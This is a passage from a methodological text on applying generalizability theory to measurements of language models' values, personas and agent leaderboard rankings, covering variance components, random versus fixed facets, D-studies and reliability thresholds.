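A source of variance that shifts all objects' scores equally does not change their order, but it does matter if the claim is about the level of a score. The objects can also be complete systems of model and software, as on leaderboards for AI agents. In Hardy and Kim's analysis of classroom ratings, both models and prompts were facets because the aim was to find the sources of error in the ratings. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of that error, so a school could not expect much improvement from switching models.

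### Personas as the target and as a source of error

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models play an assigned role, in this case an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). ADHD is not a value, but the design would work equally well for one. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, received each persona in three formats: a description in words, a paraphrase of it, and a list of ratings out of seven. The models were also tested without a persona. Fifty runs per combination produced 3,473 conversations. In each one, the model described a typical working day and filled in a twelve-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three of the models then rated the accounts of the working day on a matching scale, without seeing the persona instructions.

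The average questionnaire score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The variance in single scores broke down as follows.

| Source | Questionnaire filled in by the model | Ratings of the working-day description |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

This is a success for a social scientist who wants to simulate people with different levels of symptoms, because the persona determines almost all of the score and the choice of model hardly matters. Researchers who study artefacts of prompt wording sometimes also treat persona as the target.

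The same table shows that a single questionnaire score is a poor measure of a lasting property of the models. One paragraph of instructions can move any model's score across most of the scale. Even if we leave out the average effects of persona and prompt format, which shift all models alike, the score's reliability as a measure of differences between models would be only 0.3/(0.3 + 6.8) = 0.04. If the trait were benevolence, a high score from a model with a benevolent persona would tell us almost nothing about how benevolent that model is compared with others.

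Despite the 0.3% figure, the models differed substantially when they received no persona. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 17.9. The published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between models account for 54% of the variation (η²) in this condition, or 44% without DeepSeek, whose scores were unusually low and erratic. Persona accounts for so much of the variation in the full analysis because the researchers chose personas at opposite ends of the scale. If the condition averages had been half as far apart, with everything else unchanged, persona would have accounted for about 76%.

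The equation that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted also has no interaction terms, so it cannot show whether prompt format affects some personas differently from others. The published averages suggest that it does. For the moderate persona, the average was 15.1 with the list of ratings and 21.1 with the description in words. For the high persona, the list gave the higher average, 30.1 compared with 28.2. These differences largely cancel out over the three personas, so prompt format accounts for only 0.5% of the overall variation and the interaction ends up in the residual. Within the moderate persona, format accounts for about 40% of the variation. This may be partly because the two formats differ in meaning, since "mild levels" of the symptoms, the wording in the list, arguably describes a less affected person than one who "sometimes experiences" them.

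The questionnaire can also be expected to give highly consistent scores because it describes the same symptoms as the persona instructions. A model that has just read that it frequently loses focus only has to repeat this when it fills in the form. The descriptions of a working day are a harder test. In a second experiment, with conversations of 18 turns, the questionnaire scores hardly changed, but the ratings of what the high persona wrote fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 at the end. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the decline could also have been caused by a drift in topic or by raters judging longer texts differently. Anyone who uses a persona in long conversations should treat conversation length as a facet.

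Instructions can also change value scores. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince assigned personas to GPT-4o mini based on each of Schwartz's ten broad values, such as universalism and achievement. The model's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire shifted systematically in the intended directions.

Their study also shows how easily the object of measurement can change without anyone deciding to change it. Hyland and colleagues calculated coefficient alpha for each of the questionnaire's 19 values. In a study of people, alpha is high if those who score high on one item tend to score high on the other items for the same value. Hyland and colleagues used 300 runs of a single model with the same instructions in place of people, so alpha measured whether runs with an unusually high answer on one item also had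 unusually high answers on the others. When the model saw all 57 items in one prompt, alpha reached the usual minimum of 0.60 for 16 values. When it answered each item in a separate conversation, alpha was close to zero for all 19, ranging from −0.14 to 0.13. Chance deviations in separate conversations are unrelated to one another, so alpha would be near zero even for a model with perfectly stable values. The result therefore does not establish Hyland and colleagues' conclusion that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values. To find out how well the questionnaire distinguishes models or personas, a researcher would have to calculate alpha across them.

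For claims about personas, *Answering the persona, not the person* has a more suitable measure. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) treats each answer as the sum of an average for the question, a stable difference between personas and a deviation in the particular run. The intraclass correlation for question *o* is then

ICC_o = σ²_between,o / (σ²_between,o + σ²_within,o)

where σ²_between is the variance between personas and σ²_within the variance between repeated runs of the same persona. A value of 1 means that every persona gives the same answer each time. Wording and model are constant in this formula, so a persona's reaction to one particular phrasing counts as signal. A high value is therefore compatible with large changes after a rewording, like those in the moderate ADHD persona.

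The same distinction arises with political personas. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (ICML 2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh examined how much the opinions of simulated American voters depend on decisions that researchers rarely report. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the number of examples in the prompt, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. There were 2,592 defensible combinations, and the study used 600 specifications with six models. The three questions came from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

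The difference between partisan groups had a consistent direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on the three questions. Someone who only wants to know which side is more in favour of a policy can therefore accept a lot of variation between prompts. On gun control, however, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance (η²) and the model for 6.5%, while on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who wants to compare the models' own positions on gun control would have to average over several framings, and she would have had no reason to expect this from the other two questions.

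Crainic and colleagues also found that, on the well-posed questions, the partisan differences were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents. Averaging over more prompts would not correct this exaggeration. If it occurs across the universe of acceptable prompts, it is part of the universe score, and a more reliable measurement would only estimate its size more precisely.

### Random and fixed facets

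After choosing the objects, the researcher has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the conditions she tests represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. The tutoring company's system prompt is a fixed facet with one condition, while the pupils' questions are a random facet. Language is also fixed for a company that sells its product in exactly seven languages and tests all seven.

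The decision determines where the interaction between model and situation goes. Let n_s be the number of situations, each with its own wording and one run, and let σ²_e stand for the combined variance from wording and sampling randomness that affects the ranking of models. If situations are random, then

universe-score variance = σ²_m
error variance = σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_e/n_s

If situations are fixed, the universe score is the average over just these situations, and a model's particular reactions to them are part of it:

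universe-score variance = σ²_m + σ²_ms/n_s
error variance = σ²_e/n_s

The interaction variance, σ²_ms, counts as universe-score variance in one case and as error in the other. It is divided by n_s in both cases because a model's positive and negative reactions partly cancel out in its average. For questionnaire A from the earlier example, σ²_m was 0.40, σ²_ms was 0.50 and the remaining variance was 0.10. Reliability is the universe-score variance divided by the sum of the universe-score variance and the error variance.

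| Situations tested | Variance of the models' average scores | Reliability if situations are random | Reliability if situations are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The scores are the same in both columns, but with five situations a researcher can report a reliability of 0.77 or 0.96, depending only on what she wants to conclude. The higher figure supports a narrower conclusion: that the ranking of the models is dependable for these five situations. Wolsiefer makes the same point in a paper on tests of implicit attitudes, where results that treat the test material as fixed apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same material. If the researcher treated every facet as fixed, including the repeated samples, there would be no error by definition, but she would only be describing the answers she already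 has.

The same formulas apply to personas. A company that will use the models without any persona can treat the no-persona condition as fixed. In the *Stable Personas* data, differences between models then make up about half of the variation in questionnaire scores, instead of 0.3%.

A fixed facet is appropriate when the list of conditions is complete, for instance when a regulator specifies twelve situations that every medical chatbot must handle. Most value questionnaires have no such list. Three items on benevolence, for example, are a selection from many that would have been suitable.

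### Why situations are usually a random facet

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. In experiments comparing how fast people read two classes of words, for example, researchers treated the participants as a sample from a larger population but analysed the words as though no others existed, and then drew conclusions about the whole language. Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman had already raised the issue in 1964.

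Clark's remedy combines two tests. One, F₁, averages over the words and tests whether the result would hold for new participants. The other, F₂, averages over the participants and tests whether it would hold for new words. Neither shows that the result would hold for new participants and new words together, so Clark proposed a stricter value:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

With F₁ = 6 and F₂ = 4, min F′ is 24/10 = 2.4, lower than either. Schuurman (2011) gives a psycholinguistic example in which an effect was significant for F₁ and marginally significant for F₂, but far from significant for min F′ (p = 0.195). Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often the tests find effects that do not exist. In extreme cases, the error rate for F₁ or F₂ alone was at least ten times as high as intended. They also found that min F′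 is too conservative when the words differ little from one another or when participants react to the experimental conditions in much the same way.

In tests of language models, repeated runs often take the place of the participants, and they cost so little that the error can become much larger. Suppose two models have the same universe score for care. Both answer the same five situations 100 times each, with σ²_ms = 0.50 and a sampling variance of 0.05, and wording has no effect. Because the models react differently to the five situations, their averages will typically differ by about 0.45 points. If we account only for sampling randomness, the standard error of this difference is 0.014. With normally distributed effects, the difference will then be statistically significant about 95% of the time, although the error rate should be 5%. Additional runs make this worse because they reduce the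 standard error but not the difference.

Hyland and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o mini with GPT-3.5 Turbo is an analysis of this kind. With 300 runs per model, the two models differed significantly on 14 of the 19 values. This is good evidence that they answer this form of the questionnaire differently. It is much weaker evidence that they would differ on 14 values if Schwartz had written other items, because each value has only three items.

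Social psychologists have the same difficulty with pictures of people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, discuss tests of implicit attitudes in which participants see photographs of particular Black and white people. Researchers select these photographs from many they might have used, but rarely account for this in their analysis. Judd and colleagues recommend treating both participants and photographs as random. *Experiments with more than one random factor*, a later review, extends the approach to crossed and nested designs and provides tools for planning how much data to collect. Wells and Windschitl (1999) had already argued that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ from one another.

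The most serious objection is that nobody draws the material at random. According to Schuurman's summary, Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that Clark's correction assumes the words in each condition are a random and independent sample, whereas experimenters usually match the words in the two conditions for frequency and length, or rotate them through the conditions. They argued that this removes most of the bias, so the usual F₁ test is sufficient. The objection seems even stronger for value tests, because researchers write dilemmas to bring out a conflict as clearly as possible, and there is no register of all dilemmas to sample from.

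Careful matching prevents one group of words from being easier than the other. Most value tests avoid this problem anyway because they are crossed, but they still contain the interaction between model and situation, which matching cannot remove.

Treating the situations as fixed does not make the sample more representative. Chang and Lane note in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* that such an analysis does not permit generalization to the wider population of material. Few people want to know only what a model thinks of five invented dilemmas. A researcher can treat the situations as random without a complete list to sample from, as long as she would have been just as satisfied with other situations produced in the same way. The variance component then estimates how much the scores would change if she, or someone using the same method, wrote a new set.

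This reply does not fully answer the objection, because the dilemmas that researchers write may differ systematically from the situations that users bring to a model. The variance between written dilemmas does not measure this difference, so the error variance from an analysis that treats dilemmas as a random facet is best read as a minimum for claims about actual use. Researchers can reduce the difference by having several teams write situations independently, or by sampling situations from real conversations. A random facet is still the better default, because a fixed facet leaves out both this difference and the variation between written dilemmas.

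### When a reaction to one situation is a stable disposition

In people, much of the interaction between person and situation is stable. Calling the corresponding interaction in models "error" may suggest that it is accidental. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed answers from 2,057 people to 49 survey questions, which the same people answered twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted each question's average answer from the individual answers and divided the remaining variance into three parts.

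| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person: some people give higher answers than others to most questions | 6.4% |
| Person × question: a person's lasting deviation on a particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise: deviations that changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

The stable interaction is about 8.5 times as large as the general difference between people. A single answer has a reliability of (6.4 + 54.8)/100 = 0.61 as a measure of what a person thinks about that question, but only 0.06 as a measure of the person's general tendency. A researcher who treated the whole interaction as noise would conclude that people's answers are close to random, even though people have fairly settled opinions on individual questions.

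The ratio of 8.5 does not apply directly to value questionnaires. The 49 questions cover very different subjects, and a general tendency to answer all of them higher than other people has little meaning, so this component is unsurprisingly small. Three items on benevolence should have more in common. But diversity of subject may not be the whole explanation, because the stable interaction still made up 55.7% of the variance on the ten questions about support for policies.

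The result also affects claims about personas meant to represent a specific person. Toubia and colleagues, who published the survey data, also gave GPT-4.1 mini detailed information about each participant from other survey answers and released the model's predictions. Ahn and colleagues analysed these predictions and found that they captured about a third of the variance due to general differences between people but only a tenth of the stable interaction. The participants' own earlier answers captured 58% of the stable interaction. On a separate accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the model scored 72.7, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone scored 75.6. A simulated person can therefore give the same answers every time and still have little in common with the real one.

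Getting the total amount of variation right does not solve this. In another dataset, training GPT-4.1 on participants' answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions captured through the interaction fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The simulated people now differed from one another almost as much as real people do, though not in the same ways.

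A researcher can test whether a model's interaction with situations is equally stable, but running the same prompt again is not enough. A person who gives the same answer after four weeks has probably forgotten the first one and formed the opinion again, whereas a model with a low temperature will repeat an answer almost by construction. If the reaction persists when the researcher rewords the situation, it is at least more than a response to particular words. The most informative test uses new situations that share whatever feature seemed to cause the reaction.

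Suppose model A averages 7 for care when the person in need is a relative and 3 when it is a stranger, while model B averages 5 in both cases. If A's pattern recurs in twenty new situations, the researcher can treat the relationship to the person in need as a fixed facet with two conditions and report a score for each. The apparently unexplained interaction is then a finding about A's values. Both models' overall average of 5 is still correct for a universe in which the two kinds of situation are equally common, but it would mislead a charity whose users ask only about strangers. If the pattern does not recur, A's reaction is specific to the original dilemmas and counts as error in a claim about care in general, even if it is perfectly repeatable on those dilemmas.

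## How many situations a dependable conclusion needs

Once a researcher has estimated the variance components and decided which count as error, she can calculate how reliable a different test would be before she runs it. In generalizability theory, a *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates the components from a first set of data, and a *D-study* (decision study) uses them to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with fifty situations instead of ten.

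### Two reliability coefficients

Suppose several models answer the same n_s situations once each. A model's average score is

X̄_m = μ + ν_m + (average of the situation effects) + (average of the model's residuals)

Averaging divides the variance of the last two terms by n_s. The situation effects shift all models alike, so only the residuals matter for a comparison between models. The relative error variance is therefore σ²_δ = σ²_ms,r/n_s. The *generalizability coefficient*, which Cronbach and colleagues defined in 1972, is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between models:

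Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_δ)

In the table with three models, σ²_m was 3.33 and the residual was 2.67. With one situation, Eρ² is 3.33/(3.33 + 2.67) = 0.56. With four situations, the error variance falls to 2.67/4 = 0.67 and Eρ² rises to 3.33/(3.33 + 0.67) = 0.83. Coefficient alpha for the same table is also 0.83. Brennan explains that the two estimates always agree when the design has only one facet and every object is measured under every condition.

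Eρ² is approximately the expected correlation between scores on this test and scores on another of the same length with new situations. It is also approximately the squared correlation between the models' average scores and their universe scores.

Sometimes the level of a score matters, for instance when a company requires a model to average at least 4 out of 7 for care. If the test happens to contain situations that bring out care unusually strongly, every model will score too high. The absolute error variance includes this source as well: σ²_Δ = (σ²_s + σ²_ms,r)/n_s. Brennan and Michael Kane proposed the corresponding *dependability coefficient* in 1977:

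Φ = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_Δ)

Φ is never higher than Eρ², and the two are equal only when the situation component is zero, as it is in the three-model table after the negative estimate is corrected.

Eρ² and Φ can differ widely in practice. The essay-scoring study in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* repeated its analysis on a second sample of 78 candidates. Eρ² was almost the same as before (0.769 and 0.773), but Φ dropped to 0.533. The automated scorers still ranked the candidates dependably, but the level of the scores depended much more on the scoring conditions. A G-study that supports a ranking of models may likewise be a poor basis for a statement such as "this model scores 5.2 for benevolence".

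### A worked D-study

In the following invented G-study, models rated their agreement with a value from 1 to 7. The researcher varied the situation and the wording and ran each prompt several times.

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model, σ²_m | 0.20 |
| Model × situation, σ²_ms | 0.60 |
| Model × wording, σ²_mw | 0.10 |
| Model × situation × wording, σ²_msw | 0.30 |
| Repeated sample, σ²_r | 0.60 |
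| Situation, σ²_s | 0.50 |
| Wording, σ²_w | 0.05 |
| Situation × wording, σ²_sw | 0.10 |

The relative error contains every component that involves the model together with some condition of measurement, plus sampling randomness. We divide each component by the number of separate effects of that kind in a model's average. With n_s situations, n_w wordings that all situations share, and n_r samples of each prompt,

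σ²_δ = σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_mw/n_w + σ²_msw/(n_s n_w) + σ²_r/(n_s n_w n_r)

With 10 situations, 5 wordings and one sample, the relative error variance is 0.060 + 0.020 + 0.006 + 0.012 = 0.098, so Eρ² is 0.20/0.298 = 0.67. The absolute error variance also includes σ²_s/10, σ²_w/5 and σ²_sw/50, which add 0.062. The total is 0.160, so Φ is 0.20/0.360 = 0.56. The absolute standard error is the square root of 0.160, or 0.40 points. This is the typical distance between a model's average and its universe score.

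| Situations | Wordings | Samples per prompt | Answers per model | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 50 | A different one for each situation | 1 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Running every prompt ten times makes the test ten times as long but raises Eρ² only from 0.44 to 0.51. Sampling randomness is one of the two largest components, but averaging over ten situations already reduces its contribution to 0.06, and additional runs can't remove more than that. Ten situations in five wordings each help more than fifty situations in one wording, which require the same number of answers, even though the interaction between models and situations is six times as large as the interaction between models and wordings. This is because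 a test with a single wording does not average out the models' reactions to that wording.

Brennan describes similar results from a science assessment in Californian schools, in which pupils did five practical tasks and three raters marked each task. The variance between pupils was 0.298, the interaction between pupil and task was 0.493, and raters hardly differed in which pupils they scored higher. With five tasks and one rater, Eρ² was 0.70. A second rater would raise it to 0.72, whereas five more tasks would raise it to 0.82. The Spearman–Brown formula, which classical test theory uses to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives 0.82 for any doubling of the number of scores. It assumes that every additional score reduces all of the error, but a second rating of the same task reduces only part of it.

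A D-study can also vary only the number of repetitions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, put 250 questions to three models five times each and analysed the number of brands in the answers. The coefficient was 0.84 for a single run and 0.96 for five. The object of measurement was each combination of model and question, so differences between questions counted as signal. The coefficient would therefore be high even if the three models were identical, as long as some questions consistently produced more brand names than others. A researcher can use it to decide how many runs she needs to measure a model's answer to a given question, but not how many questions she needs to compare the models.

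### Reliability ceilings

As the number of situations in the invented example grows, every term of the relative error that contains n_s approaches zero. What remains is the interaction between model and wording:

highest possible Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/n_w)

With one wording, the ceiling is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, even for a test with a million situations. Five wordings raise it to 0.91.

A researcher who uses the same wording throughout may not notice the ceiling. If she treats her wording as fixed, the models' reactions to it count as signal, and the universe-score variance is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. With fifty situations the error variance is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.60)/50 = 0.03, so she would report a reliability of 0.91. The universe scores for this one wording have a squared correlation of 0.67 with the universe scores for all acceptable wordings. The product of the two numbers is 0.61, the value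 in the table. Brennan takes this breakdown from Kane, who used it to explain why standardizing a test can make it more reliable but less valid. Standardization removes a source of error from the narrow conclusion, but generalizing from that conclusion to the broad one remains as uncertain as before.

The design in the last row of the table avoids the ceiling without additional answers. It gives each situation its own wording, so fifty situations also provide fifty wordings. Each of the four parts of the relative error is then averaged over fifty separate effects, and the error variance is (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60)/50 = 0.032. This design needs 50 answers per model and is slightly more reliable than the one with 250. All models must still receive the same prompts, and the wordings must vary as much as those in the G-study. Fifty scenarios by one author that all end with the same question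 are closer to a test with one wording.

Such a nested design cannot separate σ²_mw from σ²_msw, so a crossed design is better for the G-study and the nested one suits the larger test that follows. When judges score free text, they are another facet and can set their own upper limit on dependability. The best design then also depends on the cost of each judgement.

### Claims about a single model

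Many claims about values concern only one model, for example that it rates care for strangers above the midpoint of the scale. Such a claim involves no differences between models, so σ²_m drops out, and Eρ² and Φ would be zero however carefully someone tested the model. The researcher needs the standard error instead.

For a single model, it makes no difference whether a situation brings out the value in all models or only in this one. Both σ²_s and σ²_ms make the model's answers vary from situation to situation, and in the invented example they add up to a within-model situation variance of 1.10. If we set wording and sampling randomness aside, the standard error of the model's average is √(1.10/n_s), and a 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For a margin of ±0.3 points,

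n_s = 1.10 × (1.96/0.3)² ≈ 47

Halving the margin to ±0.15 would take four times as many situations, about 188.

Variation in wording and sampling randomness increase the number of situations a test needs. The variance of a single answer around the model's universe score is 2.25, the sum of all components except σ²_m. If each situation has its own wording and the model answers once, a margin of ±0.3 takes about 96 situations. If all situations share one wording, the margin cannot fall below ±0.76, because adding situations does not reduce the wording variance, σ²_w + σ²_mw = 0.15. With five shared wordings, the margin still stays above ±0.34.

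These calculations use the average variance across models, but a particular model may be much more or less consistent than that average. In the three-model table, model A's four scores have a variance of 4.67 and model C's have a variance of 0.67. With the wider margins that statisticians use for samples this small, A's average is 6 ± 3.4 and C's is 2 ± 1.3. Once a researcher has a model's answers to more than a handful of situations, she should use them to estimate that model's own variance, which she can do without testing any other model.

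If the claim is that the score lies above or below a cut-off λ, Brennan and Kane's index relates the error to the distance from the cut-off:

Φ(λ) = [σ²_m + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²_m + (μ − λ)² + σ²_Δ]

The index was designed for tests of many people, where μ is the group average. For a single model, σ²_m is zero and μ is the model's universe score. The researcher does not know μ, so (μ − λ)² has to be estimated from the observed average X̄. On average, (X̄ − λ)² is too large by the error variance σ²_Δ, and subtracting this excess simplifies the estimate of the index to 1 − σ²_Δ/(X̄ − λ)². Suppose the cut-off λ is 4 and the test has 10 situations and 5 wordings, so that σ²_Δ is 0.16. A model that averages 5 gets an index of 1 − 0.16/1 = 0.84, and one that averages 4.5 gets 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

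So the same test is good enough to place one model above the cut-off but not the other. For a single model, the index contains no more information than the distance from the cut-off in standard errors, which is 2.5 for an average of 5 and 1.25 for an average of 4.5. A confidence interval is easier to understand, but the index is useful when researchers report a coefficient for each of several decisions and want them on a common scale.

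### Differences between values and value profiles

Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so researchers often ask whether a model favours one value over another. The answer is a difference between two scores, such as benevolence minus achievement, and it has its own reliability. Both the universe-score variance and the error variance of a difference follow the same rule:

variance of the difference = variance of score 1 + variance of score 2 − 2 × covariance

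The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If models that score high on one value also score high on the other, subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the real variation, but much of the error may remain.

Brennan illustrates this with invented answers from ten people to six items, each scored on two variables. The two scores had reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.59, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.30. The universe scores correlated at 0.87, so most of their variance cancelled out in the difference, leaving 0.368 + 0.369 − 2 × 0.319 = 0.099, while the relative error variance was 0.230. The errors in the two scores correlated at 0.51, so part of the error cancelled out too. If the errors had been unrelated, the reliability of the difference would have been even lower.

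The reliability of a difference between two value scores therefore depends on where the values sit in Schwartz's circle. Suppose both scores have the reliability of 0.67 from the design with 10 situations and 5 wordings, and their errors are unrelated. If the universe scores correlate at 0.8, as neighbouring values might, the difference has a reliability of 0.29. If they correlate at −0.5, as opposing values might, it is 0.75. It can therefore be easier to establish whether models give more weight to security than to stimulation, an opposing value, than whether they give more weight to security than to conformity, a neighbouring one. The correlations for models need not resemble those for people, so researchers have to estimate them from their own data. The same applies to the centred scores of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which are also differences.

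A difference between two scores can be useful even when its reliability is low. In Brennan's example, the second score was on average 0.57 points higher than the first. The difference had an Eρ² of 0.30, but its index Φ(λ) was 0.50 with a cut-off of zero. The test could therefore show that people tended to score higher on the second variable more dependably than it could show who had the largest difference. Similarly, the claim that a group of language models puts benevolence above power may be well supported even when the claim that model A does so more than model B is not.

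A complete value profile raises the same problem. Brennan describes a coefficient for profiles that compares how much a typical person's universe scores vary across variables with how much their observed scores vary.

G = variance of universe scores within a profile / variance of observed scores within a profile

In the example, G was 0.105/0.1625 = 0.65. This is higher than the reliability of the difference, 0.30, only because 0.080 of both the numerator and the denominator comes from the average gap between the two variables, which everyone shares. Without that gap, G falls to 0.025/0.082 = 0.30. If all language models rate benevolence high and power low, a profile coefficient will be high even if the test cannot distinguish one model's profile from another's. A study meant to distinguish models should therefore subtract the average profile before calculating the coefficient.

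### Where the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 come from

Researchers commonly consider a reliability of 0.70 or 0.80 sufficient. For 0.70, they usually cite the 1978 edition of Jum Nunnally's psychometrics textbook, but Nunnally recommended this value only for the early stages of research. For important decisions about individual people, he asked for at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95, because errors harm the people who are wrongly rejected.

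The standard of 0.80 also appears outside psychology. Brennan discusses a study in which Maria Llabre and colleagues measured the blood pressure of forty people three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work, to find out how many readings a doctor needs. They seem to have required a Φ of about 0.80. A single systolic reading had a Φ of 0.84 in the laboratory but only 0.38 at home, where six readings gave 0.79. People differed from one another about as much in both places, but each person's readings varied far more at home.

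One way to justify a threshold is Kane's *error-tolerance ratio*, the standard error divided by the size of the differences that matter. If these are the typical differences between the objects and their average, a reliability coefficient of 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.80 corresponds to a ratio of one half, meaning that the standard error is half as large as the spread of the universe scores. Whether this is small enough depends on the use. In Kane's example, a standard error of one ounce is more precise than a bathroom scale needs to be but far too imprecise for a laboratory scale.

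For comparisons between models, Eρ² can be converted into a more concrete number, the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If universe scores and errors are normally distributed, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(√Eρ²)/π. The last column of the table below gives the number of situations needed in the invented example, assuming each situation has its own wording and each prompt gets one answer.

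| Eρ² | Two random models in the right order | Situations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 8 |
| 0.70 | 82% | 19 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 32 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 72 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 152 |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.80 is only about three or four percentage points in this sense, so neither threshold marks a natural boundary. A test with a reliability of 0.80 still gets about one pair in seven wrong, mostly pairs of models that are close together. The number of extra items needed also rises steeply at the upper end. Brennan points out that raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

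A threshold also does not account for how reliability depends on which models are tested. With 32 situations, the relative error variance in the example is 0.05. If the researcher tested only close relatives of one model, with a σ²_m of 0.05 instead of 0.20, Eρ² would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 even though the test measured each model as precisely as before. She could raise Eρ² by including an old model with bizarre answers. The standard error does not depend directly on σ²_m, so a study should report it next to the coefficient.

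Published reliabilities are often based on a narrower universe than readers assume. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) examines 889 datasets of answers to test items and treats the items as fixed. The paper notes that its coefficients are therefore upper limits for generalizing to other items from the same content area, and calls this limitation "plausibly optimistic".

The projected number of situations is only as accurate as the estimated variance components. A G-study with few models gives a very uncertain estimate of σ²_m. The projections in the study of safety scores, for example, are based on five models. Repeating the calculation with a smaller σ²_m and a larger σ²_ms is safer than treating a result such as 32 situations as exact.

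### Evidence from leaderboards for AI agents

In an AI agent, a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The software around the model, often called a *scaffold*, gives it access to the tools, tracks its progress and turns its text into actions. Leaderboards rank agents by how many tasks they solve. Hardy and colleagues published a detailed D-study of such rankings in October 2026. Their main dataset, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, contains 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count the same model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. Most benchmarks used two scaffolds, and none used more than three.

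Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability with two objects of measurement, the model alone and a fixed system of one model and one scaffold. How well a model works with a particular scaffold counts as error when measuring the model, but as signal when measuring the system. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for the fixed systems. Five of the benchmarks show that these reliabilities depend little on the number of tasks.

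| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models, with endless tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |

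The column for endless tasks uses the same formula as the ceiling in the worked example, with scaffolds in place of wordings. The formula divides σ²_m by the sum of σ²_m and a second term, the model-by-scaffold interaction variance divided by the number of scaffolds. The largest gain from endless tasks is 0.097, on the airline benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, the 300 tasks already measure each system very precisely, and the benchmark needs more scaffolds.

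With two or three scaffolds per benchmark, the estimates of this interaction are very imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the models at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. USACO has 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. The figure of 0.375 for its models must therefore depend largely on the prior distribution and on the assumption that scaffolds would affect the other models to a similar degree. The contrast between models and systems is too large and too consistent to be an accident of one benchmark, but the individual ceilings are rough estimates.

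When a claim is about agents' performance across different kinds of task, benchmarks become a random facet. Hardy and colleagues project that a single benchmark would rank the models with a reliability of about 0.44, and that the same number of tasks spread over all nine benchmarks would reach 0.75. Their published estimates, in log-odds, show why. The variance between models is about 0.61, and the interaction variances are 0.27 for models with benchmarks, 0.13 for models with scaffolds, and 0.30 for all three. With one scaffold and enough tasks to eliminate task-related error, one benchmark gives a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to 0.76.

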